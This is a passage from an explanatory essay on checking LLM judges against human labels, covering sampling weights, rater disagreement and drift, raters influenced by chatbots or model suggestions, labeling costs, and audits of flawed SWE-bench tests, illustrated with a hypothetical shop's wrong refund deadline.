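Reviewers may need more than one example to recognize a pattern. At an error rate of 1%, they have only a 58% chance of finding at least three in a week.

These figures do not apply directly to Netflix, because its sample depends partly on the judge's decisions. To see the effect, suppose the shop labels 300 answers a week and compares a simple random sample with one drawn half from answers the judge passed and half from answers it failed.

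| | Simple random sample | Half passes, half failures |
|---|---|---|
| Passing answers labeled | 255 | 150 |
| Failing answers labeled | 45 | 150 |
| Wrong refund dates found | 27 | 16 |
| Share of labeled answers that are right | 77% | 48% |
| Specificity calculated from the sample | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The second sample contains fewer shared errors because the judge passed all of them, and passing answers were sampled less often than failing ones. It also makes the judge look far better at catching bad answers than it is. The shop can correct both percentages by counting each passing answer about 57 times and each failing answer 10 times, to match the number of answers each one represents. This brings the specificity back to 0.61.

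Kong and colleagues' formula for specificity counts every message once. Applying it to the weekly sample without weights would overstate the judge's specificity if dropped messages made up a larger share of the sample than of the output. The size of the effect depends on these shares, which the paper does not give.

### A standard that moves with the raters

The pass mark in Netflix's rule varies with how much raters disagree. If a week's messages are hard to grade, raters disagree more, the standard deviation rises, and the judge can score lower without triggering an alarm. Kong and colleagues chose this design so that the judge would not be penalized for cases that people also find difficult.

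But raters may also disagree because one of them is careless. Suppose three raters have the following specificities, measured against their majority label.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average | Standard deviation | Judge must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Careless third rater | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

In the second week, a judge that passed a third of all bad messages would still meet the standard. A standard deviation calculated from so few people is also a rough estimate. With three equally skilled raters, chance alone can make it anything from about a sixth to nearly twice its true value. A team can limit the damage by adding a fixed minimum, such as 0.80, and by investigating any week in which the raters differ unusually widely.

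The rule also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority label and the judge's does not. If three raters and a judge are each right 90% of the time and err independently, each rater agrees with the majority on 91% of messages and the judge on 88%. Comparing each rater, and the judge, with only the remaining raters would remove the raters' advantage. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether an LLM can replace human annotators. The test needs only a modest number of labeled examples, and some LLMs passed it across ten datasets.

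Netflix's rule also sets only a lower limit on agreement, so it would not raise an alarm if the judge and the raters suddenly agreed on everything, as Meta's reviewers and auditors did. A team should treat unusually high agreement as a reason to check whether the labels are still independent.

### Keeping the labels sound

#### Choosing what to label

Like any audit, a rolling sample needs a core of randomly drawn cases and a record of how likely each extra case was to be chosen. The drawback is that most labels then go to good answers, about 77% at the shop.

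A team that reviews only what its judges flag may learn little. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that at the school software company MagicSchool, only 0.6% of the judges' flags at first pointed to real failures, so reviewers had to read about 167 flags to find one. The share of correct flags rose to 49% after the company softened its rubrics, chose a suitable model for each judge and required several runs of a judge to agree before it flagged anything.

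MagicSchool also checked that its 21 judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of very serious failures. This check is sensible, but a softer rubric may let subtler failures through, and reviewers will not see those unless they also read a random sample of unflagged answers.

#### Rating without seeing the verdict

Raters should not see the judge's verdict before they give their own, because it may influence them. At Meta, the first reviewer labels without seeing it. If the reviewer and the judge agree, their shared label becomes final. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning before deciding, and more senior reviewers check a sample of these decisions.

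This saves the best reviewers' time, but it can miss shared errors. If a reviewer at the shop also remembers the return period as 30 days, the wrong answer never reaches anyone else. A team should therefore also send a random sample of agreed cases to a second person, which adds to the cost.

#### Checking the raters with old answers

To find out whether raters have changed, a team can mix old answers with established labels into the weekly work without telling anyone which they are. If each of the shop's three raters gets 20 such answers a week, a rater who normally agrees with the old labels 95% of the time will disagree with about 4 of the 80 answers in a month. A rater whose agreement has fallen to 85% will disagree with about 12, which is too many to attribute to chance.

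If only one rater has changed, that person probably needs more training. If all of them have changed in the same direction, the guidelines may be unclear, or the old labels may be wrong.

Meta hides labeled conversations in its reviewers' normal work. It also tests reviewers every two weeks, and the results led to more than 70 changes to reviewers' assignments. Investigating poor results raised the share of failed conversations that reviewers caught from 0.58 to 0.80 on one product, and the share of gaps in the merchant's data that they caught from 0.24 to 0.81 on another. Both gains were recoveries from known problems, so they do not show how much the tests would help a team whose reviewers are already doing well.

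#### Recording which rules a label followed

Each label should include its date, the version of the guidelines and the version of any policy it depends on. If a shop changes its refund policy, an answer that promises a refund within 30 days can be correct before the change and wrong afterwards. Without the policy version, labels made before and after the change look like a disagreement between raters.

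Written reasons help a team find the labels that a change affects, but Netflix collects reasons only for failures. If the shop did the same, the old answers that *passed* because they said 30 days would have no reasons attached, and it would need another way to find them. A topic tag on every answer would provide one. If the shop had 2,400 labels and a tenth concerned refunds, it would have to check 240 after the change, which would take 12 hours at three minutes each.

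Disagreement between raters can also show that the guidelines need work. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which senior experts write the standards and mostly other people apply them. A senior expert settles each disputed case, and if the same dispute recurs, the team revises the criterion's definition or rating scale. Older labels for that criterion then need rechecking.

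#### Keeping some labels out of tuning

A judge tuned on a set of labels usually scores better on those labels than on new ones. Li therefore keeps anchors out of all calibration, and Meta tests new versions of its judges on a separate fixed set.

Netflix uses each week's labels to check the judge, then adds them to the pool it uses for tuning and validation. The check is fair because the judge has not yet been tuned on those labels, but they cannot fairly test a later judge that has. A team can reserve a random part of each week's sample for later tests, before anyone looks at the results, and never use it for tuning, though this leaves a smaller tuning set.

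Even a hidden set becomes less reliable if the team consults it too often. One of the prompt-rewriting methods that Kleinkop and colleagues tested writes twelve candidate rubrics, compares them with the current one, and keeps the best of the thirteen. Suppose all thirteen were equally good, each agreeing with the trusted labels 90% of the time on average, and their mistakes were unrelated. On 100 test answers, the highest score would still be about 95%, by luck. The team should choose between candidates on other data and use the hidden set only to test the winner.

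#### Retiring old answers

Kong and colleagues describe how Netflix adds labels to its pool but not how it removes them. The pool started with 900 labels and gains 300 each week, so if the team kept them all, the original labels would make up only 38% of the total after five weeks. In a set that grows more slowly, questions about discontinued products could remain for years and count as much as questions that customers ask today.

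A team should retire answers because of their age or because the facts have changed, never because the judge gets them wrong. If a judge is right on 270 of 300 hidden answers and the team removes half of its 30 mistakes as "unclear", its agreement rate rises from 90% to about 95% even though the judge hasn't improved. Retiring answers also makes old and new scores harder to compare, so the team should score the judge on both the old and new versions of the set each time it changes.

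#### When to label more

Some events require extra labels immediately, such as a new policy, a new product line, a new version of the assistant or judge, an alarm on the anchor set, or a sudden rise in complaints. The labeling cost is hard to plan because several of these can happen in the same week.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends running at least two different models as judges on the same outputs. Growing disagreement between them could serve as an additional trigger, since it can reveal a problem before people have reviewed anything. Google also recommends checking whether a judge gives the same score twice and comparing its scores with those of experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. Only the comparison with experts can expose a mistake all the models share.

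Business results can serve as another check, though they are hard to interpret. In Netflix's five-week test, viewers who saw the messages watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them than viewers who saw no messages. This suggests the messages were useful, but not that the judges had picked the right ones.

Schultzberg (2026) warns in a Spotify post, *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, that the link between test scores and user behavior rests on assumptions that can change over time. Noise can also make the link look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, test scores appear to explain 24% of the variation in online results when the true figure is 60%. A team that sees a weak link should therefore measure the noise before concluding that its labels are wrong.

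Labeling only after certain events takes less work than labeling every week. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a product recommendation system that collects new expert labels at major version updates and retrains its judge if agreement has fallen substantially. This would catch the effects of an update, but not a policy change between updates. Kleinkop and colleagues found that neither a schedule nor a trigger based on errors was best in every setting for deciding when to rewrite a judge's prompt. The gaps in their schedule grew from 30 replies to 152, which suits a judge that is becoming more stable better than one whose inputs may change at any time.

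### The cost of a year of labels

The work begins before the first usable label. For another Netflix judge, which grades show synopses, writers went through eight practice rounds of about 50 synopses each to agree on what the rubric meant before the company built its reference set of about 600, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The practice rounds added about two-thirds to the number of synopses people had to read.

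The weekly work requires at least three ratings on each of 300 messages, which is at least 900 ratings, or 45 hours if each takes three minutes. The shop could reduce the hours by using one rater for most answers and three for those it wants to keep in its hidden set.

| Task | Ratings per week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One rating for each of 300 random answers | 300 | 15 |
| Two more ratings for 60 of them, which go into the hidden set | 120 | 6 |
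| Three ratings for each of 20 old answers | 60 | 3 |
| Checking old labels after rule changes (average) | 40 | 2 |
| Extra labels after other events (average) | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 600 | 30 |

One rating per answer is often enough for the weekly quality estimate, because a careful rater's mistakes matter less there than the number of answers. The hidden answers need more care because the team will reuse each one many times. If the shop retires each one after six months, the hidden set will level off at about 1,560 answers.

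Combined with the judge's verdicts, 300 random labels measure the week's quality to within about 3.5 points. Pooling four weeks of data narrows the margin to about 1.7 points, as long as quality has stayed the same.

This plan takes about 1,560 hours a year, most of one person's working time. The shop could reduce the hours by sampling every three months, but an error that began just after one sample could then continue for a whole quarter before the next. At 900 wrong refund dates a week, that is 11,700 customers with the wrong deadline. A weekly random sample would contain, on average, 27 of these wrong answers in the first week.

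## What if the trusted labels are themselves wrong?

The shop's raters will catch the wrong refund dates in their weekly sample only if they know the new deadline. Critics of human labels argue that people are no more reliable than the models they check. Raters disagree with one another, change their standards, consult chatbots, and sometimes face outputs that are too long or too hard to check. Only some of these problems hide the errors that a judge shares with the product.

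### When raters disagree

Raters often disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two collections of human preferences between chatbot answers.

Experts disagree too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this disagreement in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software, and a pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a program's code. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68%. But on average they rated a change as 90% of the way to acceptance, so many of the rejections probably concerned details.

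Some disagreement is noise, which a team can measure by asking the same person twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean everyone repeated their first rating exactly. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points on the eleven-point scale to clearly exceed the noise. Two researchers this inconsistent would often disagree even if they had identical standards.

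Other questions have no single answer. If raters still disagree when they have the same facts and guidelines, adding more raters will not resolve the disagreement. Suppose 60% of the shop's customers find the assistant's tone friendly and 40% don't. A majority of three randomly chosen customers would call it friendly 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 would do so 98% of the time. The larger group gives a more consistent result, but 40% of customers still disagree with it. For this kind of question, the shop should report the 60% instead of recording "friendly" as the truth. The refund deadline is different, because a rater who reads the policy will correct a wrong label.

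Low agreement between a judge and its labels may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reused labeling tasks from 14 published papers and gave some of the texts to 165 crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The workers disagreed more on texts that LLMs or the original human annotators had also disagreed on. LLMs agreed with the original annotators about as often as those annotators agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the original annotators less often, and both results held on easy and hard tasks. A team that hires cheaper raters may therefore end up with labels worse than its judge's verdicts.

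### Standards that change as people read

People often work out what they want from a product only when they see its output. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They found that developers kept revising their criteria as they graded outputs, much as teachers update a rubric when they notice a common mistake. Because the criteria depend on the outputs, a new prompt or model can change them again.

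At the shop, a rater might pass the first hundred answers that give the right deadline, then notice that many of them leave out who pays for return postage. If the rater fails later answers for this omission, the early and late labels follow different standards, and averaging them doesn't give a valid score under either standard. The team has to regrade the early answers.

A new criterion is not always an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed the same drift in experts and ordinary users, and asked whether they were refining their standards or just reacting to the particular outputs they saw. Some themes in their original criteria became less common after they read outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. A team can test a new criterion on a fresh sample. If it rarely changes a label there, it probably reflects a quirk of the first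 batch.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a scoring tool, Attune, that treats drift as normal. It derives criteria from scored examples by looking for what outputs with the same score share and how they differ from the rest. The criteria must account for every example, including the early ones.

Drift can also make a system appear to improve. After the first round of ratings, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM evaluator to match the researchers' scores and used it to pick new ideas for the second round. The apparent gain disappeared once they subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the repeated idea. That rating rose by an average of 0.44 points, but the 95% interval, −0.12 to 1.01, includes zero. The evidence that the gain was unproven is therefore stronger than the evidence that the researchers became more lenient. The relative weight the researchers gave to qualities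 such as originality and clarity stayed stable.

### When a model's opinion reaches the rater

Labels that come partly from a language model can systematically favor the judge's mistakes, unlike noise and drift, which make labels less precise and harder to compare over time.

#### Raters who use chatbots

Paid raters can paste their task into a chatbot. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of this by recording keystrokes and pasted text in surveys of 250 people about drones and privacy. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, they estimate that the share of participants who used an LLM for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, two marketplaces for online work. They found no sign of LLM use in a group of 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced LLM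 use but also lowered the quality of the answers. Xu and Malkin could not confirm individual cases, but *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific, based on a keystroke tool. About 9% of its 928 participants gave answers consistent with help from AI or another outside source, despite measures to deter them.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, most often to evaluate a model's outputs. 44 of them had noticed answers that came from an LLM. The usual clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work. A team would have fewer clues if raters only clicked "pass" or "fail", because there would be no prose to examine.

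The effect on the shop depends on how many raters do this. Suppose some copy the verdict of a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the shop's judge, while the others always give the right label. The table shows the quality the shop would estimate from a large sample when the true figure is 77% and the uncorrected pass rate is 85%.

| Share of raters who copy the chatbot | One rater per answer | Majority of three raters |
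|---|---|---|
| 9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 80% | 83.4% | 84.2% |

These shares come from surveys with written answers, so they are only a rough guide to rating work. They still show that a majority vote helps when few raters copy and makes things worse when most do.

#### Raters who see the model's answer first

Honest raters can repeat a model's mistakes if they see its suggestion before deciding for themselves. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, five people labeled each of 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Some worked alone and others saw GPT-4's suggested themes.

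| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the human majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The score in the last row is F1, which reaches 1 when the model finds every theme in the human labels and adds no others. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the human labels it was checked against changed. With the suggestions, the five people worked no faster but agreed with each other more often, so the usual reliability statistics would make the second set of labels look better.

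These were crowd workers on a subjective task, and experts might resist more, but experts can be misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms along with ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers planted the errors, so the effect of a real product could be larger or smaller.

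#### Keeping the two opinions separate

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) compares several ways to involve people. Having them approve a model's verdicts invites what it calls the "rubber-stamp effect". Having them rate answers without seeing the verdicts avoids this but gives them no help. The paper prefers a third approach, also used in *PRBench*, in which experts write down what a good answer must contain and the model only checks whether an answer contains it.

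OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a check of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and formed their own view before reading a model's analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken, compared with 200 for the model-based review, which also included a final human decision. The two reviews differed most on tests that fail to catch incomplete solutions, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the model-based review.

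The engineers' labels therefore contained information that the models had missed. However, the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had chosen, so they could not find faults in the other 445.

### Outputs that are too hard to check

Some outputs take more time or knowledge to check than raters have. Feng and colleagues timed 20 graduate-level annotators as they compared pairs of answers. Pairs from models of very different ability took 7.3 minutes on average, and pairs from a single strong model took 10.4. At 10.4 minutes each, checking 300 pairs once would take 52 hours.

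Even several experts can miss a flaw. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the benchmark, all of which had passed the original review. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 96 problems unsolved, so flawed problems may have caused many of these failures.

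Difficult outputs are especially risky because a rater who can't check a claim may judge it by how plausible it sounds or whether it fits what they already believe. LLM judges can make the same mistake, and adding more raters who can't check the claim either won't correct it. A team can do more by making the output easier to check, for example by splitting a long report into separate claims, supplying the source documents or letting raters run the code. The shop's refund answers need no special expertise, but the rater should have the current policy open rather than rely on memory.

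### Can a team assess judges without labels?

Feng and colleagues conclude from these problems that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. They propose SAGE, which tests judges only on whether their verdicts are consistent. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, which makes 19,500 judgments. This costs less than $7 with a cheap model, whereas Feng and colleagues estimate that human experts would cost about $82,000.

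SAGE produces two measures. *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. *Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, whatever the correct ranking is.

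The second measure therefore gives a lower bound on the number of errors, but no upper bound. A judge that ranked the six answers in reverse order of quality would get every pair wrong and still have a perfect score of zero on both measures.

Feng and colleagues argue that consistency is nevertheless a good guide to accuracy in practice. Across 13 LLMs, the rank correlation between each measure and the error rate was about 0.88 on RewardBench 2 and about 0.80 on LLMBar, two benchmarks with labeled answers. This is good evidence that SAGE can help a team eliminate weak judges. But Feng and colleagues needed labels to establish the correlation, and it describes differences between models, so a team can't use it to identify which errors a particular judge shares with the team's product.

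The comparison with people is also weaker evidence against human labels than it first appears. The table gives instability scores (lower is better) for two LLMs and the human annotators. The easy set compares answers from six models, while the answers in the hard set all come from one strong model.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 |
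| Human annotators | 0.145 | 0.332 |

Feng and colleagues showed each LLM both orders of a pair but gave the two orders to different people. The human score therefore measures how often two people disagree, while each LLM's score measures how often it contradicts itself. Despite this disadvantage, the human annotators scored better than ten of the 13 LLMs on the hard set, although they saw only a sample of the questions.

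When the judge wrote a rubric for each question and applied it to every pair, instability fell by 16.1%. But greater consistency can come with lower accuracy, as one version of *UDA* showed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of the same risk whenever models evaluate models without an outside check.

A judge can give a stable verdict while ignoring the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench and reversed the meaning of the grading criteria without changing the answers. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so only 16.8% of the time for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been exact opposites, although the researchers checked them by hand. Swapping the order of two answers would not reveal this fault, because the criterion stays the same.

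### Tests and outcomes as ground truth

Software tests depend on human judgment too, because a person has to decide what they check. METR compared the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified with maintainers' decisions on 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers reviewed each change without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

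METR adjusted each model's acceptance rate by dividing it by 68%, the acceptance rate for human changes that the projects had previously accepted. A model with a raw rate of 34% got an adjusted score of 50%. Test scores were still 24 points higher on average than the adjusted scores. Some rejected changes were badly written, while others failed to fix the problem or broke another part of the program.

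METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models might do better. Still, a test pass was a poor trusted label for a team that wants code it can accept without changes.

Tests also reject correct solutions. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the 138 problems had tests that required a particular implementation. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't request. METR found this kind of fault in only one of 27 problems, but OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are more likely.

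If a model has already seen a task's solution, its code may deserve to pass the test, but passing no longer shows that the model can solve a new problem. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or specific details for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting results on that benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew the recommendation after its second audit, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole benchmark, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

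Real outcomes have their own distortions. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that people's ratings of LLMs reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A team should therefore look for outcomes that depend on the fact it wants to check, such as refused refunds at the shop, although this evidence is incomplete and slow to arrive. If one in 20 of the customers who heard the wrong deadline tried to return something too late, each week's 900 wrong answers would lead to 45 refused refunds, all at least two weeks after the purchase.

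### Different mistakes matter more than few mistakes

A trusted label doesn't have to be perfect to expose a shared error. It has to be wrong on different answers from the judge.

Suppose the shop can hire one of two groups of raters. The first group knows the current refund policy but is careless, and each rater gets a random 10% of labels wrong. The second group is careful but still applies the old 30-day deadline, so its members all make the same 1,000 mistakes as the judge. Raters in both groups label 90% of the 10,000 answers correctly. The true quality is 77%, and the table shows what the shop would find if it labeled a large random sample.

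| | Careless raters who know the policy | Careful raters who remember 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 90% | 90% |
| Estimated quality with one rater | 71.6% | 85% |
| Estimated quality with a majority of three | 75.5% | 85% |
| Estimated quality with a majority of five | 76.5% | 85% |
| Refund answers that one rater would mark wrong, out of 1,000 | 820 | 100 |

The careless raters give a poor estimate at first, but it improves as the shop adds more of them, because their mistakes are independent. They also mark 820 refund answers wrong, while the judge marked only 100 wrong, so the problem is noticeable even with one rater per answer. The careful raters agree with the judge on everything, so however many of them the shop hired, it would measure the judge's accuracy as 100% and leave the dashboard at 85%.

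Real raters fall between the two groups because they make some random mistakes and also share some of the judge's biases. The agreement rate alone does not show how much of each there is, which is a reason to combine different kinds of evidence. A software test may reject correct code because of a function's name, while a judge that reads the code may pass a bug that the test would catch. A person can investigate the cases where the two disagree.

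To check answers that the judge and the raters agree on, the shop needs a source that neither of them used. It could take 50 random answers that both passed and check every factual claim against its current policies. If the raters also remembered the old deadline, about five of the 50 would be wrong.
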